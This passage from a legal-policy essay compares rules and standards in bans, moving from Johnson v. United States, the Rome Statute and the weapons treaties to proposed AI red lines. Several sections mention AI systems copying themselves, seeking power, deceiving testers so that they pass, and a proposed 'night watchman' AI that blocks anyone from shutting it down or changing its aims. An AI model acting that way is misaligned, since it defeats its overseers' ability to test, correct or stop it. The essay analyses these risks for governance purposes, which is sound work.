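The last reading matches the reason for having the list, but American courts had trouble applying something close to it. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, or conduct that "otherwise" presented a serious risk of injury. The Supreme Court spent years deciding which other crimes were similar enough, then ruled in *Johnson v. United States* in June 2015 that the clause was too vague to enforce. Justice Scalia wrote that it was unclear how to estimate the risk of a crime or how much risk was enough, and that the named crimes gave little help because they differed so much in how dangerous they were.

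The ruling came a few months after *Catalogs* appeared, and it counts against the essay's claim that a well-drafted catalog is safe from such challenges. Its reach is limited, though, because the law made judges imagine the typical version of each crime, and Scalia distinguished laws that require judges to assess how risky a particular person's actual conduct was. An enforcer who examines a real laboratory would be assessing actual conduct, but would still face the problem of how much risk is enough.

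Resemblance also depends on what people know. Before the 2024 warning, a biologist would probably have said, if asked, that a mirror bacterium was not similar to the pathogens in Annex A.

### "Other inhumane acts"

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, combines a list with a general clause. Article 7 lists ten kinds of crime against humanity, from murder to apartheid, and then adds "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health. The clause derives from the 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which used the shorter phrase "other inhumane acts". The Red Cross lawyer Jean Pictet explained the reason for such wording in a commentary on the Geneva Conventions. He wrote that no list could keep up with the imagination of future torturers, and that the more complete a list was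 made, the more restrictive it would become.

The Rome Statute narrowed the older clause on "other inhumane acts" by requiring that an act be similar in character to the listed crimes and intentionally cause serious harm. Another article forbids judges to extend the definition of any crime by analogy, so they must treat the clause as a crime with its own elements and cannot use it to widen the others. In a 2008 decision about the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, judges at the International Criminal Court said the clause was no longer the catch-all that earlier tribunals had used.

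Forced marriage is the clearest success of the clause on "other inhumane acts". Rebel commanders in Sierra Leone and Uganda gave abducted women and girls to their fighters as "wives". No treaty named this as a crime against humanity. In 2008 the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that forced marriage was an inhumane act distinct from sexual slavery, because it also imposed a false marital status and its duties. In 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in Uganda's Lord's Resistance Army, of forced marriage under Article 7, and its appeals judges upheld the conviction in 2022.

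Ongwen committed these acts between 2002 and 2005, before any international court had ruled on forced marriage. The lack of notice troubled few people because he could hardly claim to have thought forced marriage was innocent. But a researcher might well see nothing wrong with an experiment that falls under a clause covering "anything similar".

The clause is also narrower than its wording suggests, because an act is a crime against humanity under Article 7 only if it belongs to a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The court has therefore already found such an attack when it asks whether a particular act resembles the named ones. Lawmakers could build a similar filter into a catastrophe list by applying the clause only to, say, self-spreading organisms or materials above a certain quantity. This would make the clause more predictable, but the enforcer would again miss any danger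 that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the filter.

### A broad ban with a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, bans any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and amount are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text reproduced in OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

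Chlorine shows why the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention separated the schedules, which list chemicals for inspection, from the ban on chemical weapons. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and the OPCW's investigators have blamed the Syrian air force for several chlorine attacks. It is on no schedule because water companies and factories everywhere use it and inspectors could not check them all, but using it as a weapon still breaches the convention.

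The Salisbury poisoning was therefore illegal in March 2018, two years before the Novichok entries took effect. Britain did not have to argue that the agent resembled sarin. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions without waiting for an amendment.

The treaty obliged Russia to declare any chemical weapons programme, whether or not the chemicals were listed, and Britain accused it of having concealed one since the 1970s. But routine inspections are based on the schedules, so a laboratory that worked only with unlisted Novichoks would not have been routinely inspected. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes. The Salisbury attack came five months later.

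Listing the agents only partly improved this. States now have to declare facilities that make them, except laboratories that produce less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine. The OPCW has also added reference data on the new agents to the database that laboratories use to identify samples. But Costanzi and Koblentz note that states need not declare facilities they have already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists first developed the Novichoks.

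The broad ban also depends on somebody being willing to enforce it. After the Navalny poisoning, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts. The experts were ready to go, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a bundle of documents that answered none of them. Any member could have demanded a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site in another member state. No member has ever demanded one, and Kelle thinks that doing so in this case would have deepened the political divisions and might not have proved who was responsible.

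This design suits weapons better than accidents, since a ban that depends on purpose permits experiments done with good intentions that could go wrong. An enforcer of the sample laws could adopt the same division of labour without the test of purpose. The general harm standard would define what is forbidden, and inspectors would use the annexes to decide where to look first.

### A ban with no list at all

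The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains only a broad ban. States may not develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty names no organisms, requires no declarations and has no inspectors. Its permanent staff is a handful of people in Geneva. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

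The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to check. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. Inspectors with a list of agents might have discovered the programme earlier, though the Novichok nerve agents suggest that a government can also hide a weapons programme from inspectors.

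States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits and a list of agents. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. Biological weapons are harder to detect by inspection than chemical ones because a few vials can seed an arsenal, whereas a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, and because the equipment used to make them can also make vaccines.

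The members took up the matter again in December 2022, when they set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification, according to the US statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to verify compliance with the treaty using artificial intelligence, without explaining how. As of October 2026, the convention still has no inspectorate. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027, and a binding system agreed there would need ratification before inspections could begin.

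### Principles first, rules later

Both treaties fixed the form of the law at the start. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and three colleagues, proposes changing it over time for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The paper recommends that lawmakers begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how developers comply and urgently build up their own expertise. As knowledge grows, the requirements would probably become more specific, for instance by obliging developers to test each model for named dangerous abilities using a set procedure.

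The proposal rests on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. If so, a detailed rule written today would probably require the wrong thing, and companies would follow it to the letter. In the proposal, principles and rules are two ends of a spectrum, and different requirements may belong at different points on it.

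Regulators have since adopted the first part more readily than the rest. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Every signatory must examine four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and search for others, which makes the code close to a catalog. The European Commission's power to enforce the Act's duties on these developers was due to begin in August 2026. The laws in California and New York don't have officials approve developers' safety plans in advance, so they provide less of the close supervision that Schuett and his colleagues wanted.

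Turning principles into rules requires experience. In Kaplow's account, courts learn from precedents, which require a steady supply of cases. Catastrophes are too rare to provide that, but some have lesser versions that happen often. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a 1 in 100 chance of a leak every year, and each leak has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic. In five years a regulator would see about 50 leaks, with about a 0.5 percent chance that any of them started a pandemic. The regulator could learn from those leaks which seals fail and which procedures people skip, and write rules about both. The leaks would provide almost no evidence about whether 1 in 10,000 is the right figure.

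Other dangers, such as a plague caused by mirror bacteria, have no smaller version that a regulator could learn from. After five years under a principle such as "research should be safe", the regulator would know no more about them than it did at the start, unless someone had done theoretical work. It would also have the most discretion in the years when it knew least, and a mistake made then might be permanent.

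Rules can also start strict and be loosened later, as happened with genetic engineering. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might be dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules for the research it funded, which banned several kinds of experiment and set precise levels of containment for others. The agency began relaxing the rules in 1978 and within a few years had exempted most of the work.

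Strict rules came first there because a mistaken ban was easy to reverse, while a mistaken permission might not have been. Scientists lost a year or two to the delay and lifted the restrictions as evidence accumulated. But that evidence came largely from thousands of permitted experiments in which nothing went wrong. A ban on creating mirror bacteria would rule out such experiments, so lawmakers could loosen it only on the basis of work that stops short of a living cell, such as tests of how the immune system handles single mirror proteins.

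## Proposed ban lists read entry by entry

Lawmakers usually amend a ban list or add a general clause to cover something the list leaves out, but the entries already on a list can also be vague. For example, "No AI system may unduly increase its power" could be item (4) of the sample list, after the pathogens and chemicals, and would leave the enforcer about as much to decide as the sample standard does. Several groups have published lists of dangerous activities to ban, most of them about AI, and many of their entries are standards.

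### Clear cases and doubtful ones

Even a well-drafted rule doesn't settle every case. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a public park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even in core cases. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out.

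Every entry on a list has borderline cases, but fewer of the cases that matter are borderline under a rule than under a standard. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park is usually easy to apply because almost everything people try to drive in is clearly a vehicle, while almost every experiment worth arguing about is a doubtful case of "unreasonable risk".

In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that the choice between the two matters less than lawyers suppose, because the people who apply a law push it towards the middle. Officials with a strict rule find exceptions, consult its purpose or ignore small breaches, as police often do with drivers a few miles per hour over the limit. Officials with a vague standard develop tests and checklists to keep their work manageable. This takes time and many decisions, and it doesn't always happen.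 Four decades after Montana first passed a law requiring "reasonable" speed, its highway patrol still had no guidelines on what that meant. An enforcer preventing catastrophes may make too few decisions for its standards to develop into rules.

### "Any nuclear weapon test explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The treaty doesn't define "explosion", so its central ban is less clear than it looks.

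Weapons scientists run experiments in which chemical explosives crush a little plutonium. If there is too little plutonium to sustain a chain reaction, the experiment is "subcritical", and both the United States and Russia openly conduct these. With slightly more plutonium, a chain reaction starts and may release as much energy as a few pounds of TNT, which can be less than the chemical explosives release. Early in the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, American officials wanted to permit such experiments, and France wanted to permit much larger ones. In August 1995 President Clinton chose "zero yield" instead, and the other nuclear powers at the talks came to accept it. Literal zero yield is impossible, since some atoms split even in a lump of plutonium on a shelf. The American government takes the phrase to mean that no self-sustaining chain reaction may occur.

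In 2019 the head of US military intelligence said that Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield, which Russia denied. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later he said that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary then said that the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions, so even the word "test" was ambiguous. In February 2026 a senior State Department official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China denied it. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged explosion, 12 seconds apart, but could not tell what caused them.

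The accusation against Russia depends on how "explosion" is defined, because without the zero-yield reading, an experiment that yields a few pounds might or might not count as one. The dispute over China's alleged preparations is about the facts, since a blast of hundreds of tons is a nuclear explosion under any definition.

Neither problem matters much for item (1) of the sample list, which bans detonating a nuclear explosive. An experiment that yields the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT cannot kill a million people, and the ban clearly covers a weapon that can destroy a city. Small tests still worry governments because they may help a state design better weapons. Drafters who wanted only to prevent catastrophe could permit explosions below a ton, but rivals would then have to measure tiny explosions from a distance and argue over whether one had reached 0.9 or 1.1 tons. A limit of zero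 is easier to agree on, much as "no poison gas" was in Schelling's example.

### Five red lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. After a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, IDAIS published the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five limits on AI systems and calls the list "non-exhaustive".

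| Red line | Words that decide a case | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | A rule, apart from "improve" |
| Seeking power | "unduly increase its power and influence" | A standard |
| Helping to develop weapons | "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | A standard, plus two treaties |
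| Cyberattacks | "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | A standard that a figure could turn into a rule |
| Deception | "consistently" cause designers or regulators to misjudge whether it might cross the other lines | A standard |

Copying is the clearest of the five, because whether a system copied itself is a question of fact, and so, usually, is whether a person approved it. "Improve" is harder to apply. A system that rewrites its own training code is clearly covered, but one that keeps notes on its mistakes and consults them later also gets better at its work, and that alarms no one. Approval can be unclear too. If a manager signs a form in January approving every copy a system will make that year, the wording doesn't settle whether a copy made in December had "explicit" approval.

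The ban on copying also applies to systems that are able to copy but never do, so an enforcer has to test each system. A successful copy during a test proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

The word "unduly" makes the ban on power-seeking a standard. A guest post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, supports red lines but concedes that this one is difficult. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. The post suggests instead banning actions that give the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This replaces "unduly" with "substantially", and read literally it would forbid an AI system to order itself a faster computer. The post also suggests a list of special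 cases, which would be closer to a rule but, like any list, would have gaps.

The entry on weapons has a similar problem, since a good chemistry textbook also increases people's ability to design weapons. Referring to the two conventions adds less precision than it seems to, because both rely heavily on purpose and bind states, not software. The entry on cyberattacks would be clearer with a dollar figure for losses, such as the $1 billion in California's SB 53, though the loss from an attack depends partly on how well the victims defend themselves. The entry on deception depends on the four other red lines, so it is as vague as they are. Deception is also unusually hard to test for, because a system that successfully deceived its testers would pass.

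Vague words such as "unduly" matter more because IDAIS wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A developer would have to show that its system will never "unduly" increase its power, but wouldn't know what an enforcer would consider undue. According to the OECD guest post, the makers of many current language models probably can't prove that their systems will stay within any given red line, and if they can't, they should redesign the systems. An enforcer who read the list literally could therefore use its five entries to stop most of the AI industry, while a lenient one could accept a few tests and stop almost nothing.

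### Ten examples and no list

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computer science.

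The call itself contains no red lines. Its organisers define them as "specific prohibitions" and offer ten examples, none of which the campaign endorses. The examples vary a good deal in precision:

| How precise | Examples |
|---|---|
| Close to a rule | Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons; AI that deceives users into thinking it is human |
| Part rule, part standard | Generating child sexual abuse material, or "manipulative" interactions with children; AI replicating or "significantly" improving itself without authorisation; AI that nobody can shut down at once if "meaningful human control" is lost |
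| A standard | Weapons that kill without "meaningful human control"; mass surveillance and social scoring; manipulating large populations through superhuman persuasion; uncontrolled release of AI that can disrupt critical infrastructure; AI that "facilitates" the development of weapons of mass destruction |

Even the ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has borderline cases. Suppose a computer recommends a launch, and an officer who has always followed its recommendations in exercises has two minutes to approve it. The officer formally decides, but the computer may have more influence on the outcome.

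The organisers have since expanded the cyberattack example. In 2025 it was one sentence about uncontrolled release. It now also names three kinds of attack, using phrases such as "novice actors", "at scale" and "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". The entry now draws more distinctions but also has more words that need interpretation. Diver found roughly the same thing when he added a list of factors to his standard for pilots.

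One critic argued in an online exchange with an organiser that most of the examples weren't red lines. He defined a red line as a clear threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed. AI systems already impersonate people and help with mass surveillance, and arguably already help with weapons. Their ability to replicate improves gradually from one model to the next, so there is no natural place to draw a line. To show how little the format excluded, he wrote three bad red lines, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population. He also feared that signatories believed they were supporting very different policies.

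The organiser replied that the vagueness was deliberate. Naming particular red lines would probably have made the statement fail, and even the core team was unsure about the wording and thought some versions would do harm. He said diplomats and scientists should negotiate the lines, and a technical body could define them in detail and update the definitions as knowledge grew. He also thought an arbitrary threshold could still be useful. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers work to limits such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and people accept these limits even though the figure could have been ten times higher or lower.

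He is right that a rule can be arbitrary. Nothing special happens at 55 miles per hour either, but officials can measure speed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor or an aircraft will fail because they can specify in advance how it might fail. The most capable AI systems have too many uses, in too many settings, for anyone to do the same, so nobody could apply a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 to them precisely.

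The organiser also offered some stricter candidates. One would ban the release of any AI system that a panel of experts judged to have a "non-trivial probability" of killing everyone. Although listed as a specific ban, this is a general harm standard. Another, from OpenAI's own safety policy, would halt development once an AI system produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. This is much closer to a rule, but it would confirm the danger only after months of rapid progress.

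A red line can have a precise number if it measures something other than the danger itself. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026), a single-author working paper, argues that nobody could list every harmful output, and proposes red lines for the values an AI system favours when it has to choose between two. A model crosses one of these lines if it chooses security in at least 95 percent of the choices that involve it. Anyone can rerun the test and get a similar figure, and one of the seven models Lee tested crossed that line. Lee acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these preferences predict what a model does outside the test.

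### The deadline at the end of 2026

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggested two ways to meet their deadline. The UN General Assembly could pass a resolution that welcomed the red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing governments could issue a joint statement and begin negotiating a treaty. In the first six months they held six workshops in five countries, and the same six subjects came up each time:

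- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Agreement on subjects is easier to get than agreement on wording.

The idea won support at the UN in September 2026. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly later that month for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. At the same meeting, President Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. An agreement without the United States would leave out several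 of the leading developers.

Autonomous weapons, one of the ten examples, have their own talks in Geneva, and Guterres had separately wanted treaty negotiations on them to begin by the end of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November governments agreed to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding limits. Three days later, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a request for safeguards on a timetable that runs well past the campaign's deadline. With five weeks left before that deadline, governments were still far from the agreement on red lines that the campaign wanted.

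### Banning dangerous research

The most precise limits in any of these proposals come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would contain these numerical rules:

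- No one may train an AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations.
- Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- No one may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the other limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that the numerical limits would fail without this ban. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. If the limits were lowered at the same pace, they would eventually cover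 ordinary home computers.

The ban on research is a standard that depends on a prediction even the researchers may be unable to make. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation. An enforcer at the time would have had to recognise that paper as a large step towards superintelligence before anyone had built on it. A mathematician's faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers would pose the same problem, because it would help weather forecasters and engineers as well as AI companies.

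The proposal deals with part of this by listing approved methods instead of banned ones. Developers who train models between the two limits could use only methods on the list, and an inspector who found anything new would treat it as evidence of banned research. Checking a method against such a list is easy. But the list also stops harmless new methods until someone approves them, and it does nothing about ideas that people work out on paper. The proposal calls for the ban to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars, but allows for extending it later to other approaches to AI if needed.

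### Bans that are already law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known list of AI bans in force, has prohibited eight practices since February 2025. Some of the bans are close to rules, such as those on building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and on using AI to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Others need much more judgment, such as the ban on manipulation, which applies when a system distorts people's behaviour "materially" and is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

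Article 5 has moved towards a middle ground between rules and standards, as Schauer described. Shortly after the bans took effect, the European Commission published about 140 pages of guidance with examples of what each one covers. The examples make the vague entries more like rules. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places already had exceptions for finding kidnapping victims, preventing an imminent attack and locating suspects in certain serious crimes, so officers have to judge whether a threat is serious enough.

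In 2026 the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will sometimes be unclear whether an image is "intimate", but courts have decades of experience with laws against sexual images of children. No entry in Article 5 of the AI Act deals with catastrophe, which the Act leaves to its standard on "systemic risks".

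The same pattern appears in many other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the rules that bear on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries, excluding the United States and China. It found 127 prohibitions, some in laws and others in guidance, strategies or unfinished bills. The table shows what these prohibitions target, with the paper's approximate shares.

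| What the ban targets | Number | In binding law | Names a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability of AI | 24 | A fifth | Two fifths |
| An outcome | 13 | Not given separately | Not given separately |

Officials can test a capability before a company releases a system, but they can usually find a banned use only after it has started. An enforcer trying to prevent catastrophes would therefore mostly need bans on capabilities. At most about five of the 24 bans are both binding and paired with a way to detect breaches. No ban in the sample sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities.

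Absolute bans are the least likely to come with any monitoring, and 27 of the 39 name no means of detection. Across all 127 prohibitions, 56 percent don't say who would notice a breach. Most of the rest rely on the regulated company to monitor itself or don't name a monitor. Only about eight, or 14 percent of the rest, name an outside monitor. Many absolute bans are in criminal codes, where the police normally wait for a complaint, which works badly for a law meant to stop something before it happens.

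Schwab and colleagues also found four different ways to word a ban on losing control of AI. The United Arab Emirates' ethics documents say AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales, in Australia, asks about limits on self-replication and working off switches. India's guidelines call for human approval before AI takes critical actions, and the EU's code of practice tells developers not to proceed under certain conditions. The Australian version is the closest to a rule. An AI system could satisfy it and still break the Emirati one, for instance by lying to users while its off switch works.

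### The night watchman's duties

Eric Neyman, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them, proposed an enforcer with a much shorter mandate in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The name comes from the "night-watchman state" in political theory, which does little except protect people from violence and theft. The superhuman AI he has in mind would leave ordinary crime to governments. Its duties, roughly from the most precise to the least, are:

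- stopping one country from invading another
- stopping catastrophes such as genocide and the release of a deadly virus
- stopping anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims, except by procedures that everyone agreed on beforehand
- stopping or auditing projects that might create a rival superintelligence
- stopping countries from claiming large parts of space too early
- stopping other kinds of permanent "lock-in", such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power
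- stopping "underhanded negotiation tactics"

His example of an underhanded tactic is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Most people would object to that, but diplomacy is full of threats to impose tariffs, withdraw aid or publish embarrassing information. The night watchman would need a theory of fair bargaining to decide which of these are underhanded. Mandates often grow through later interpretation, but this one would cover diplomacy from the start.

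The decisions would also affect who gets what. A reader of the proposal pointed out that countries now bargain knowing that war is a last resort. Once the night watchman rules out war, each side's bargaining power would depend on the worst thing it could still do, and the night watchman would decide what that was.

Even the ban on invasion, the clearest duty, is doubtful in the case that matters most, Taiwan. China regards the island as its own territory, so it would not call an attack on it an invasion. Neyman says an explicit exception for Taiwan might be necessary to get China's agreement, though he would regret it. A ban with that exception would be precise, but it would permit one of the most likely causes of a war between great powers.

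Neyman proposes that the major powers settle foreseeable ambiguities by compromise before anyone builds the system. For the rest, a court-like group of people, AI systems or both could decide what the mandate means. Alternatively, the night watchman could settle doubts itself, either by simulating a chosen panel of people and doing what they would agree on, or by working out a fair bargain between the world's powers, weighted by their power. He adds that this last instruction would need to be better specified.

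Unlike a real court, a simulated panel can answer any number of questions at once, including questions from governments that want to know beforehand what they may do. If the night watchman published the answers, this would remove some of the uncertainty that troubled Montana's drivers. But outsiders could not check whether the simulated people had reasoned as the real ones would. The choice of panel would also determine many answers in advance, so governments would fight over its members as they do over judges.

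Changing the mandate would require a consensus of the major powers. Neyman doesn't want the treaty to name the United States and China, because either might be unimportant in a hundred years and a permanent role would be hard to undo. The UN Charter, for example, still gives a veto to the five countries its drafters chose in 1945. Without names, however, somebody has to decide which countries count as major powers, and borderline countries will care a great deal about that decision.

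### What a ban can name

The entries closest to rules all name something people can count or an event at a definite moment, such as a nuclear explosion, a listed virus in a freezer, a number of computing operations, an AI system copying itself, or a machine giving the order to launch a missile. Inspectors who disagree about how dangerous these things are can still agree on whether one is present or has happened. Nuclear weapons suit this kind of ban best because every design depends on the same scarce materials.

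Bans on other activities can be precise only if they use a proxy. A limit on computing operations is a proxy for what an AI model can do, and a list of pathogens is a proxy for the ability to start a pandemic. These bans are clear when they take effect but become less accurate as algorithms improve or biologists find new ways to make a virus. Drafters have to keep adjusting them or set them with a wide margin of safety.

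Nobody has yet found a precise way to define activities whose danger depends on degree, purpose or later consequences. These include seeking power, manipulating a population, helping someone design a weapon, coercing another country without force, and doing research that might lead to something terrible. Lawmakers can sometimes ban an earlier, more concrete step. For example, they can't define every experiment that might produce a deadly new virus, but they can forbid companies to sell made-to-order genetic material without checking what it encodes. That ban wouldn't cover a team that makes its own.

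An entry without such a step is a standard, even if it has a number beside it, and it leaves open the same questions about risk and proof as the sample standard.
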